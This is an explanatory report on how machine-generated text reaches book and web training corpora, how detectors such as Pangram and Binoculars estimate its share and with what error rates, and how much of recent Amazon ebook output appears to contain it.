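# Generated text in book and web corpora and its effect on later language models

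## How books and web pages become training data

Generated text is text that a language model has written or substantially rewritten. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have published a great deal of it in books and on web pages. Developers train language models on books and web pages, so newer models learn in part from what older ones wrote. Some researchers expect this to damage later models, while others think ordinary care in choosing the data will prevent the damage. Who is right depends partly on how a text gets from its publisher into a model. Most texts are never used, and those that are pass through several programs first.

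### What a model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, short strings of characters that often occur together. A common word may be a single token, and a longer one several. *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (Tarkowski, Keller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "incompetence", which may break into three. Software also cuts long documents into chunks before training. In the paper's illustration, a 900-page book of 400,000 words becomes about 50 chunks, which reach the model in random order.

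Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program looks up which token does come next and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would have had a higher probability. Over a corpus of N tokens, the quantity it tries to make small is the average loss:

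L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

A model learns frequent patterns easily because L is an average. Suppose an adjustment lowers the loss by one unit wherever a certain pattern occurs. If the pattern occurs once in a thousand tokens, L falls by 0.001. If it occurs once in ten million, L falls by one ten-thousandth of that amount, and the adjustment has correspondingly less influence on training. A frequent pattern also appears in many settings, which helps the model separate its essential features from accidental ones, while a fact that appears on only three web pages provides just three examples to learn from.

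The tail of a corpus is the many words, facts and styles that each occur rarely. Each one hardly affects L, but together they include much of what a specialist would want from a model. If any step between publication and training changes how often a rare item occurs, it also changes how well the model learns that item.

### From a book to a training corpus

The best public record of how a developer gets its books concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Three authors sued the company in 2024, and the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes where its books came from. The first source was pirate libraries. In early 2021 one of Anthropic's founders downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books. The company then downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis that June and at least two million from the Pirate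 Library Mirror in July 2022. The files were ebooks or scans. These counts include duplicates, and the company held five copies of one plaintiff's novel, *The Herd*.

In 2024 Anthropic turned to printed books. It hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, who wrote briefly to large publishers about licences but let those conversations lapse and bought books in bulk from distributors and retailers instead. Contractors cut the bindings off millions of books, many of them second-hand, scanned the pages into PDF files with machine-readable text, and threw the paper away. A judge held that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were both fair use under US copyright law, but that Anthropic had no right to stock a permanent library with pirated copies. A $1.5 billion settlement covering more than 482,000 of the pirated books won final approval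 in July 2026 (ABC News, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026).

Other companies seem to have started scanning books. According to The Publisher's *Apple ran its own book scanning project, court papers say* (2026), plaintiffs suing Apple allege that it began a scanning project called Project Borders in 2025, and Meta's Project Vellum dates from the same year. Evidence from further down the supply chain is thin. Sataua (2026), in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’*, describes an order from a firm called 2077AI for 3,001 titles, to be shipped to China. Most were academic, and most dated from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT. The firm did not reply when asked what the books were for.

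Developers who get ebook files from publishers don't have to scan printed books. In November 2024, HarperCollins agreed to license a limited number of older non-fiction titles to an AI company, with $2,500 each for the author and the publisher over three years, according to The Bookseller's *HarperCollins and AI*. Authors could decline, and some did. Wiley, a scientific publisher, sold access to academic and professional books for model training in a $23 million deal, as Fortune (2024) reported. However, Tarkowski and colleagues point out that most books still in copyright are out of print and that there is no official register of who owns them, so even a developer with plenty of money would find most of them impossible to license. Ebook files also need processing before they can be used for training. The builders of the Pile, an openly documented training corpus, had to modify a conversion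 program to preserve chapter structure and keep tables legible.

Libraries supply older books. Google has scanned some 40 million volumes, many of them from partner libraries, and may already train on some of these. In June 2025 Harvard released nearly a million of its volumes to AI developers under the name Institutional Books 1.0. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI needs more data. Will library stacks be their next frontier?*, the collection spans 254 languages, draws most heavily on the nineteenth century and contains about 242 billion tokens. No language model wrote any of it, but it is small by current standards. Meta had said it trained its latest model on more than 30 trillion tokens, counting images and video, so the Harvard release would make up less than one percent of such a corpus.

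Anthropic's engineers browsed the company's central library by language, subject and author, sometimes opening individual books, and copied the subsets they thought best for a given model. Each of the training mixes described by the US District Court for the Northern District of California included only a fraction of the scanned print books. Software then stripped headers, footers and page numbers from the working copies, and at this stage the company could also delete duplicates or drop a whole category. The company then tokenised the remaining text and trained on it.

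Tarkowski and colleagues give several reasons for training on books. Books are long, so even an excerpt usually contains more connected prose than a web page, and a model can learn from it how an argument or a story holds together over a long stretch of text. Books have usually been edited, and they come with a title, an author and a year, which web pages often lack. They also cover centuries and subjects that the web covers poorly. These reasons are plausible rather than tested, but Anthropic did compare training with more books, fewer books and different books, and became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to a first-rate model. In one internal document, the company valued "good writing" of a kind "an editor would approve of". The court thought the company could have managed without books if it had hired writers and paid for more rounds of training.

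Someone can self-publish a generated book without an editor ever seeing it, and the file will have a title, an author and a year like any other. A developer who assumes that books are good training data because publishers edit them and turn manuscripts down may therefore include books that no publisher checked.

### From a web page to a training corpus

Web pages take a shorter route than books, with almost no human judgement of individual documents. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the public web as the largest source of training text. The pages are collected by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes a new snapshot about once a month, and many developers start from there instead of crawling the web themselves. In the August 2026 snapshot, about 70 percent of usable pages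 came from the less-linked 99 percent of domains, which included the sites of a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor.

Next, a program extracts the main text by removing menus, advertisements and code. Pages with hardly any text are discarded. For their count, Visokay and colleagues required at least 500 characters, which excluded login screens and pages containing only navigation.

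Deduplication then compares documents with one another and keeps one copy of each, or of each group that is nearly identical. A press release collected from four hundred sites may be reduced to a single copy. Removing these repeats increases the share of rarer text in the corpus. But the usual methods compare wording, so they can miss pages that give the same content in different words, which a language model can produce very easily.

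Developers then apply a quality filter. Some filters are simple rules about length, odd symbols or repeated lines. Others are small models that score each page by its similarity to examples the developer considers good. Both kinds can remove a large part of a crawl. Generated text is mostly fluent and tidy, so a filter that favors those qualities may well keep it, while giving a low score to a forum post in dialect by an expert on diesel pumps. Filtering can therefore remove rare knowledge even from a crawl that contains no generated text, which is one possible explanation when a model lacks such knowledge.

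Last, the developer sets mixture weights, which determine how much of the training run comes from each source. Without them, each source would count in proportion to its size, and web text would far outweigh everything else. The developer can use the weights to train the model on a small collection of books several times while using much of the web only once or not at all.

### Published, collected, trained on

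Generated text can be measured as a share of three things. The first is newly published text, such as this month's new titles in a shop or new articles online. The second is a collection, such as a crawl or a library of scans, which holds old material along with new. The third is the tokens a model is trained on, and the effect on the model depends on this share.

The published share is usually higher than the collected share, because collections include older text. The published share can level off while the collected share keeps rising, as new pages are added to the old ones. Visokay and colleagues stress this difference between new content and total prevalence, and their estimate of about 24 percent of crawlable pages in August 2026 measures the collected share. The gap may be much wider for books, because someone who buys millions of second-hand print books gets mainly what people wrote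 years ago, however many of the shop's new listings are now generated.

Filtering and weighting can make the generated share of the text a model trains on (the trained share) differ from the generated share of the text collected (the collected share). Suppose a developer has 900 billion tokens of web text, 20 percent of it generated, and 100 billion tokens of books, 2 percent of it generated. The collected share is 18.2 percent. If the developer draws 70 percent of the training tokens from the web and 30 percent from books, the trained share is 14.6 percent. With the same weights, a filter that removes half of the generated web text and nothing else lowers the trained share to about 8 percent. A filter that instead removes half of the human web text and none of the generated text raises it to about 24 percent, about three times as much from the same collection. These shares are measured in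 tokens, and a share of pages or titles equals a share of tokens only when generated and human texts are equally long.

Developers seldom publish how much of their training data is generated text, or even the figures needed to work it out. Google's paper on its Gemini models lists web documents, books and code as sources of pretraining data, but the passage that Tarkowski and colleagues quote gives no proportions. In the copyright case, Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing the make-up of various training mixes and then withdrew it, and the judge held the gap in the record against the company. Nearly all measurements of generated text therefore cover text as it was published or collected, and anyone who applies them to a particular model has to guess at the steps between that stage and training.

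### Kinds of generated text

According to Sataua, an Anthropic spokesperson listed public web data, commercially acquired datasets and "internally generated data" as sources of Claude's training data. The last of these is deliberate synthetic data, meaning text that a developer generates for training. The developer picks the model, writes the prompts, often supplies a source document for the model to rework, and can check, limit or discard the result. Unlabelled generated text, by contrast, gets into a corpus without the corpus builder knowing what it is. Nobody has a record of which model wrote it or from what, and nobody chose how much of it to include. Because of these differences, an experiment in which deliberate synthetic data improves a model is weak evidence that unlabelled text is harmless, and failures with carelessly generated text are equally weak evidence against synthetic data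 in general. Synthetic data that one developer posts online becomes unlabelled text for the next developer who crawls it, unless the label is kept with it.

Much text is only partly generated. A model may have written a whole page from a one-line prompt, or it may have improved the grammar of a page whose facts, order and opinions are the author's own. Visokay and colleagues count both, defining AI-generated text as text "generated with or revised by language models". That definition suits a study of how widely the tools are used, but the two kinds of text could well differ as training data. An AI-edited article on a rare disease may keep all of the physician's knowledge and lose only the phrasing, whereas a fully generated one contains whatever the model had learned about the disease. A single figure for both kinds does not show how much of the knowledge in the text came from people.

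Two concerns about generated text in training data need testing. The first is that later models will become less varied. Visokay and colleagues expect earlier models increasingly to shape the conventions and style of newer ones. If that influence is strong, models would settle on a narrower range of words, sentence forms and ideas. The second is that later models will lose rare knowledge. A model that has learned rare facts poorly will probably write about them less often, or less accurately, than people do. Where its text replaces human text in a corpus, the next model has fewer chances to learn those facts. Either loss could occur without the other. For example, a model could write in many styles and still know less, so a test of variety does not show whether it has lost knowledge.

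## How generated text is detected and counted

The harm either loss could do depends on how much generated text reaches a corpus. Most of this text is unlabeled, so researchers estimate the amount with detectors, programs that judge whether a language model wrote a text. According to Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*, researchers who tested 14 detectors in 2023 called them "neither accurate nor reliable". The best ones are now far better, but their errors can still move an estimate by several percentage points.

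A detector usually gives each text a score and flags texts that score above a threshold chosen by the user. Sensitivity is the share of generated texts that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of human texts that it leaves unflagged, and the false-positive rate is one minus specificity. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but also lowers sensitivity.

### Trained classifiers and predictability

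Many studies of generated text in books and on the web use Pangram, a commercial detector. It is a neural network classifier that its developers trained on many texts of known origin until its scores separated the human texts from the generated ones. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) describes training in rounds with "hard negative mining", which means finding human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and training it further on such cases. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram cuts a long text into segments, scores each one and then produces an overall label. The company has also released an open version, built on the small language model Llama-3.2-3B, which researchers can run on their own computers.

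Binoculars needs no labelled examples. It runs two related language models over a text and uses the same kind of loss that developers minimise in pretraining. The first quantity is one model's average loss on the tokens that are actually there. The second is the average loss that results when the other model's predictions stand in for the actual tokens. The score is a ratio:

B = loss on the actual tokens / loss on the other model's predictions

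A low ratio suggests generated text, because language models mostly write tokens to which other language models also assign high probability. Dividing by the second quantity corrects for unusual subjects. A generated story about a submarine captain who keeps bees contains many improbable words because of its prompt, so it could be mistaken for human writing if only the first quantity were used. But the next token is hard to predict throughout such a story, so the second quantity is also high and the ratio stays low.

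### Measured error rates

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and on versions of them by each of four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as generated and missed between 1.3 and 2.7 percent of the generated ones, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7 percent of the human passages. An older open-source classifier, trained on the output of the 2019 model GPT-2, flagged 95 percent of the human passages, so a classifier can become useless once the models it was trained on are out of date. Half of the human passages came from novels on Project Gutenberg, which are mostly old enough to be out of copyright. They are probably easier to distinguish from a 2025 model's prose than a new self-published thriller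 would be.

Short texts give a detector less evidence. Pangram's false-positive rate reached 2.5 percent on restaurant reviews under 50 words. Jabarian and Imas also ran the generated texts through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to evade detection. Pangram still detected nearly all of the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres.

In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI tested a simpler way to evade detection, using newer models. It showed each model five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10 percent of these imitations, though it had caught all 297 passages written from a plain prompt. The miss rate was 1 percent for fiction, 25 percent for scientific writing, and 48 percent when Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated scientists. If authors of technical books prompt their models this way, a count will miss a larger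 share of generated technical books than of generated novels.

Pangram flagged none of Epoch's 495 human passages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no false positives in 200 texts from before 2022, but that sample is too small to rule out a false positive rate of 1 percent. A detector with that rate would still have about a 13 percent chance of flagging none of the 200.

Web pages are messier than the passages in these tests. Visokay and colleagues set the open version of Pangram and Binoculars to flag 1 percent of human text in a benchmark, then ran both on English pages collected before 2022, when hardly any generated text was online. The false-positive rates came out at 4.5 and 3.0 percent, and they varied with the kind of page:

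| Pages collected before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov sites | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Most-linked sites | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| English plus another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

False flags tended to fall on the same sites, which suggests that the detector responds to page templates as well as prose. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 older pages, but its low error rate is little help in judging a study that used the free product.

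Sensitivity varied even more. On RAID, a benchmark of text mostly from 2023-era models, open Pangram caught 72.0 percent of the generated English texts and Binoculars caught 72.7 percent. On generated texts in other languages, open Pangram caught 36.3 percent and Binoculars 15.1 percent. Pangram 4 caught 70.8 percent of the same non-English texts, so most of them were detectable. Visokay and colleagues chose not to run Binoculars on non-English pages. Their non-English figure for open Pangram is a rough average, because they had no test texts in the languages of more than half the non-English pages they sampled.

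Binoculars also did worse on the live web than its benchmark results suggest. Binoculars flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the recent pages that open Pangram flagged. Most of the information in Visokay and colleagues' estimate comes from one detector, though they present the estimate as based on two.

Detectors also differ on text that a language model has edited or helped to write. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged none of a set of research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but after a model had lightly edited them, it flagged 64 percent and GPTZero flagged 38 percent. These flags would be correct for Visokay and colleagues, who count AI-edited text, but false alarms for someone who wants to know whether a person supplied the facts and the argument. Binoculars tends instead to miss text that is mostly generated. In a set of essays that people had written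 with a model, the model had typically produced about three quarters of the tokens, but Binoculars flagged only 34 percent of the essays, while open Pangram flagged 94 percent.

### From the flagged share to the true share

If researchers know a detector's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct for its errors. Let p be the true share of generated texts and q the share that the detector flags. The flagged texts include generated ones that the detector caught and human ones that it flagged by mistake:

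q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 10 percent of a collection and has a specificity of 99 percent. If its sensitivity is 60 percent, the estimated share of generated text is p = 0.09 / 0.59, or 15.3 percent. If its sensitivity is 40 percent, the estimate is p = 0.09 / 0.39, or 23.1 percent, which is about 50 percent higher. With a sensitivity of 60 percent and a false-positive rate of 4.5 percent, the true share would be 9.9 percent, almost the same as the share flagged, because false positives and missed generated texts nearly cancel.

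An error in the sensitivity figure therefore directly affects the estimate of generated text. Open Pangram scores almost perfectly on the EditLens benchmark, but its developers trained it on other texts from the same collection. Visokay and colleagues left that benchmark out, which lowered their sensitivity figure for fully generated English text from 89.9 to 72.5 percent. Keeping it would have made their estimate of generated text about a fifth too low. They also estimated specificity separately by language, page length and site type. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives the flagged share without a correction.

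### Old text as a control

Specificity is the easier rate to measure, because nearly everything published before 2022 is human writing. Researchers run the detector on older texts from the same source as the new ones and count any flags as false positives. Visokay and colleagues used 30 crawls from 2019 to 2021. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, included 9,923 Amazon ebooks from 2020 to 2022 in their sample and found that the share flagged was close to zero. Older texts are a better test than a benchmark because they contain the same genres, page layouts and scraps of menu text as the material under study. This method slightly overstates the false positive rate, because early models such as GPT-2 generated a few of the old pages.

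However, tests on old text cannot measure how often a detector wrongly flags what people write today. People who read a lot of model output may pick up its phrasing, and a detector may then flag prose they wrote unaided. In the study of research abstracts, Pangram flagged 14.9 percent of published originals from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9 percent. Some of the authors surely used a model, but others may only write like one, and nobody has a record that would separate the two groups.

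Researchers can't use old human text to measure a detector's sensitivity to newer generators, so they rely on benchmarks, which quickly go out of date. Epoch's results with 2026 models are reassuring about text generated from plain prompts, but Epoch tested commercial detectors, while Pew Research Center and Visokay and colleagues based their main estimates on the open version of Pangram.

Visokay and colleagues tried to allow for both problems by letting the error rates shift once, after 2021. With that shift, most versions of their model estimated that between 22 and 24 percent of pages in August 2026 were generated, compared with 27.7 percent without it. When they let specificity drift gradually in a pilot run, the estimate fell to between 9 and 22 percent, depending on how much drift they allowed. A rise in flags can mean more generated pages or more false alarms on human ones, and the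 flags alone are not enough to tell which. The narrow interval around the published figure holds only if a single shift is a fair description of how the error rates changed.

The share of AI books found by a detector can be checked against an estimate that doesn't use one. Reimers and Waldfogel assumed that people would have kept releasing as many titles a month as in 2022 and attributed all growth since then to AI. If monthly releases triple, for example, two thirds of them are counted as AI books. This estimate closely followed the detected share. The assumption is crude, because the number of human-written books could have risen or fallen for other reasons, but a badly wrong detector would be unlikely to match the estimate year after year.

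### What counts as a generated book

Two accurate detectors can produce different totals if their users count different things. Reimers and Waldfogel scored a 1,000-word preview of each book and counted the book as AI unless the preview was rated fully human. This method would classify a novel with a human opening and a generated second half as human, and would count a book as AI even if its author used a model only for the introduction.

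Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, scored the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels and other fiction. They found some AI text in 37.1 percent of the books and more than a quarter AI text in 20.0 percent. The share counted as AI books therefore depends on how much generated text a book must contain to count.

Neither figure measures the share of generated words, which is what matters for training. If all the books were equally long, the three groups would be consistent with a share anywhere from 5 to 24 percent. The low end assumes that books in the last group barely pass the cutoff, and the high end assumes that they are entirely generated.

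Counting a work as containing generated text when any passage is flagged also makes false positives more likely in long works. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one human passage in a thousand and scores a novel in 80 passages. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 7.7 percent. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found this effect in essays written before ChatGPT. False-positive rates rose when the researchers pooled each applicant's essays, and also when they counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use.

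Studies of the web also differ in how much of each page they score. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) scored only the longest paragraph of each English page and dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. Pew Research Center scored the body text of each page with an open detector and counted scores of 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. It chose that cutoff to match the results of the commercial detector Pangram 3.3, so their totals agree partly by design.

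### Large samples and single books

If the illustrative detector from earlier, with 60 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, checks 1,000 books of which 153 are generated, it flags 92 of those and about 8 of the 847 human books. A researcher can correct the total for the 61 missed books and the 8 false alarms without knowing which books they are, but any single flagged book still has about an 8 percent chance of being human-written. That chance depends on the share of generated books in the collection. If only 10 of the 1,000 were generated, the detector would flag 6 of them and about 10 human books, so most of its flags would be wrong.

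A larger sample reduces chance error but does not correct a wrong estimate of the detector's sensitivity, which would bias a count of five million pages as much as a count of five thousand. Agreement among studies that all use Pangram's detectors is also weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 and the open version tend to miss the same texts, so they left Pangram 4 out of their model.

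Detectors from different companies disagree often enough to matter for an individual author. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports that GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 newspaper articles that Pangram labelled as AI. Asking a person to decide may not help. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites experiments in which readers identified generated text at about chance level, although people who use language models daily for writing did much better on non-fiction. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the case was unresolved when Visokay and colleagues described it.

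## How much generated text is in new books and book collections

More than half of the English-language ebooks published on Amazon in 2025 appear to contain generated text. Few of them sold well, so the share is much lower among the books people read. It may be even lower among the books developers train on, but nobody seems to have measured that.

### New ebooks on Amazon

Reimers and Waldfogel counted new ebooks using the search page of Amazon, which has over two thirds of the world's ebook market. For each month from January 2020 to December 2025, they searched for new English-language ebooks in each of 30 categories and recorded the number of results. Amazon rounds large counts to the nearest 10,000, so for the seven biggest categories they added up the subcategories instead. About 100,000 ebooks came out each month until mid-2022, rising to over 300,000 a month by late 2025.

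They then ran Pangram on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen titles, weighting the results to match the full list. The share with detected AI text was close to zero through 2022. It rose to 30 percent during 2023, 45 percent during 2024 and more than 60 percent during 2025. The averages for whole years are lower, because the share was still climbing within each year. Multiplying each average by that year's releases gives the last two columns of this table:

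| Year | Ebooks released | Share with detected AI text | Titles with AI text | Titles without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,287,514 | near zero | near zero | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1,758,187 | 23.1% | 0.41 million | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1,841,872 | 33.6% | 0.62 million | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3,075,328 | 52.7% | 1.62 million | 1.45 million |

The number of titles without AI text has stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 million a year, so across the whole shop, generated books have added to the human-written ones rather than replaced them. Reimers and Waldfogel found further support for this in a complete list of the 479,650 books released in eight small subcategories since 2008. Authors who had published before 2023 released more books from 2024 on than expected from their earlier publishing habits.

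Growth in new releases varied widely by category. In travel, the busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many releases as the busiest month of 2022. The ratio was 6.9 for sports and outdoors, 5.3 for self-help and 4.5 for computers and technology, but only 1.3 for literature and fiction, and education and teaching shrank slightly. Travel and computing also had the highest shares of detected AI text, while comics and children's books had the lowest. Business had the third-highest AI share of the 30 categories, but its releases grew only 1.6-fold. Generated titles may have displaced human ones, or people who already wrote business books may have started using a model.

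A more recent count, of religion books only, was higher. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* that Originality.AI, which sells a detector, flagged 63 percent of more than 2,000 religion books published on Amazon in the year to August 2026. Religion ranked only twentieth of 30 categories for AI text in the 2023–2025 data. Either the share kept rising quickly or this detector flags more than Pangram does, and we can't tell which from the published figure.

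Most of the new titles have few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings as a stand-in for sales, after checking it against sales estimates for older ebooks, and adjusted it for how long each book had been available. Books with AI text received 61 percent fewer ratings than human-written books of the same category and month. They also had lower star ratings and worse sales ranks. The gap in ratings narrowed between 2023 and 2025. No AI books were in the group with the most ratings in 2023, but more of them had reached the higher levels by 2025. Using a model of demand, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that the AI books of 2025 made that year's new ebooks worth about 7 percent more to buyers than the human-written ones alone, a small gain for a doubling of the number of titles.

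Much of the gap comes from who uses AI. In the eight subcategories, more than 40 percent of the 2023–2025 books by new authors contained AI text, compared with about 10 percent of those by authors who had published before. Among the returning authors, the more successful ones used it less. When the same author published books with and without AI text, the AI books still did worse, but the difference was only 35 to 40 percent as large as the overall gap. A developer who bought only from authors with a book out before 2023 would avoid a large part of the generated text without running a detector, but would also miss every new author who wrote without AI.

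### Self-published novels tested in full

A preview covers only the opening of a book, but Chakrabarty and colleagues obtained the complete text of 14,419 novels and other genre fiction published between January 2023 and March 2026. Nearly all were self-published. The researchers requested some books from authors, borrowed some from libraries and bought the rest. One of the five largest US publishers gave them daily Amazon sales figures. They removed titles whose sales rank had never been better than 1.5 million, to exclude books that practically nobody bought, then sampled each genre roughly in proportion to its number of releases.

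The researchers scored each book by the percentage of its segments that Pangram labeled anything other than "human written", so AI-edited passages could count as well as fully generated ones. They found no AI text in 62.9 percent of the books. Another 17.1 percent had some, in up to a quarter of their segments, and 20.0 percent had what the researchers called a substantial amount, in more than a quarter.

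At the paper's other cutoffs, 24.9 percent of the books had more than a tenth of their text flagged, and 15.0 percent had more than half flagged. Rogelberg adds that nearly 1,000 of the novels, or just under 7 percent, were over 90 percent generated. If the books are equally long, these figures together narrow the earlier range for the flagged share of the text from 5–24 percent to roughly 12–19 percent.

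Books with substantial AI text made up a smaller share of sales than of titles. From pre-orders through the first 90 days on sale, they accounted for 12.1 percent of sales and 11.3 percent of revenue. Books with a little AI text sold about in proportion to their number, with 16.2 percent of sales, and books with none accounted for 71.7 percent. Only a tenth of the top 5 percent of sellers had substantial AI text. However, books with substantial AI text rose from almost none of the sales among the sampled books in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The highest-earning book in this group took in $643,000 from 80,431 sales. A developer who selects books by sales would therefore get less generated fiction than one who takes every book, but this method is becoming less effective.

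Some of the volume comes from very productive authors. Of 385 author names that released more books with substantial AI text after their first, 287 published more books per month than before. The most productive quarter of the 385 accounted for 60.5 percent of those later books, and a few names put out dozens of books a year. Amazon limits self-publishers to three new titles a day, which is far above even that rate.

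Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the supply of books with AI text is cutting into what human authors earn. In their sample, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while revenue grew 8.9-fold. This comparison exaggerates the effect because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. Almost everything on sale in the first quarter was new, while later quarters include older titles whose sales had faded. A fairer comparison uses each book's first 90 days after release. By that measure, revenue per book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of eight genres even among books with no AI text. Human authors could respond by writing less, but so far the release counts for returning authors suggest the opposite.

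### Rare phrases in the best-selling novels

A later model could still learn something rare from a generated novel if the novel's wording were unusual. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the wording of the 200 highest-earning books with substantial AI text and the 200 highest-earning books with none. They looked for expressions of at least five words that also occur in existing books, and counted an expression as rare if it appeared in no more than five volumes in Google Books and was absent from a web snapshot of 4.7 trillion tokens. One example is "The question circled his mind like a vulture." A book's score is the percentage of its tokens that fall inside at least one rare expression, so overlapping matches do not count twice.

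Books with substantial AI text scored 41.6 percent on average, compared with 37.2 percent for books without it. The gap was wider among the top 50 of each kind, at 45.0 against 37.7 percent. A set of 200 novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes averaged 19.1 percent. Books with substantial AI text tended to score higher if they earned more, while the other books showed no clear relationship between earnings and score, but this difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.063).

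The test cannot establish the researchers' view that successful AI books recombine distinctive language from the books that models trained on. *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026), from Ai2, whose search tool the team used for the web snapshot, explains that a match doesn't prove where a phrase came from or who wrote it. Google Books also contains generated books, so two novels written by the same model could match each other. Scores also differ much less between AI and human bestsellers than between human bestsellers and prize-winning fiction, which suggests that genre has more to do with the score than AI does.

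A high score also doesn't show whether a book would be good or bad for the tail of a training corpus. The test is about phrases, and a book can be full of rare phrases but contain no rare facts. The score is the same whether the rest of the book's wording is common or unique.

### Why one study finds 53 percent and the other 20

Reimers and Waldfogel's 52.7 percent is for 2025 alone, while Chakrabarty and colleagues' 20.0 percent covers more than three years. Adding up the table above for 2023 to 2025 gives 2.65 million titles with AI text out of 6.68 million, or 39.6 percent. The difference to explain is therefore between about 40 and 20 percent.

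Part of the difference comes from the kind of book studied. A study of novels leaves out travel guides and computer manuals, the Amazon categories with the highest share of AI text. Romance, literature and fiction, mystery, and science fiction and fantasy are all among the eight categories with the lowest share.

How each sample treats unsold books also matters. The Amazon-wide sample includes every title, however obscure. Of its 2023–2025 books that went through the detector, 38 percent had no sales rank when the economists checked in April 2026, meaning they had no sales recent enough to be ranked. The fiction sample leaves out most such books. Because AI books sell worse, this excludes a larger share of them than of human books.

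The two studies also used different thresholds. If Chakrabarty and colleagues had counted every book with any AI text, as Reimers and Waldfogel did, their figure would have been 37.1 percent instead of 20.0 percent. That is close to Reimers and Waldfogel's 39.6 percent, but the agreement is partly coincidental, because a detector has many more chances to flag something, rightly or wrongly, in a full text.

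How people appear to use these tools also depends on how much of each book the detector checks. Only 4.94 percent of the previews mixed human and AI text, and the rest were entirely one or the other. Mixtures were common in the full novels, which include the later chapters that a preview leaves out. The economists' sample is the better guide to a corpus of everything on Amazon, while the full-text study is better for fiction that people buy and is the only one of the two that gives any idea of how much of the wording is generated.

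### Why official counts missed the rise

The usual statistics showed little growth in new books through 2024. Reimers and Waldfogel report that US copyright registrations for books and similar texts went from 152,000 in 2020 to 156,000 in 2024, with ups and downs in between. Counts of ISBNs, the standard numbers that identify each edition of a book, were also nearly flat. According to Publishers Weekly's *Book output topped 4 million in 2025* (2026), Bowker, which issues ISBNs in the United States, counted 2.46 million for self-published books in 2022 and 2.55 million in 2024, a rise of 3.5 percent. But Amazon's new ebooks increased by 43 percent over the same two years.

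Amazon gives every ebook its own identifier, and people who publish there often get neither an ISBN nor a copyright registration. Friedman notes in *Book output tops 4 million in 2025 in the US* that the latest ISBN total is too low because many ebooks have no ISBN.

The rise did appear in Bowker's figures in 2025. Self-published ISBNs rose 38.7 percent to 3.53 million, while traditional publishers' ISBNs rose 6.6 percent to 642,242. Andrew Kovacs of Bowker attributed the self-publishing increase partly to new tools that help authors write, distribute and market their books, and also mentioned how easy it has become to issue a title in several formats. A hardcover, a paperback and an ebook of the same title each need an ISBN, so one text may be counted three times, and the 38.7 percent increase includes both new books and new editions.

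Bowker did not test any of the books for AI text, but their subjects suggest that some may contain it. Travel and self-help, two of the fastest-growing categories on Amazon, are among the six that account for over half of the increase in ISBNs. Another of the six is games and activities, with 354,684 self-published titles in 2025, but books of mazes, for example, would add little prose to a corpus.

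### Libraries and Google Books

Developers have often taken their books from libraries, and many librarians find it difficult to keep generated ones out. American Libraries' *Books by Bots* (2025) describes a librarian in Virginia who ordered a children's book about rabbits from a publisher with nearly 500 titles on sale. The catalogue showed her only the cover. The printed book stated that rabbits make their own clothes, and she now suspects that a model wrote it. Another librarian found that her audiobook collection included more than 100 thrillers read by a synthetic narrator, all from one literary agency. Many of the agency's copyright records exclude "text generated by artificial intelligence", and one lists a novel as 60 to 80 percent human-written. The agency's president said that only a small portion of its titles combined human and AI writing.

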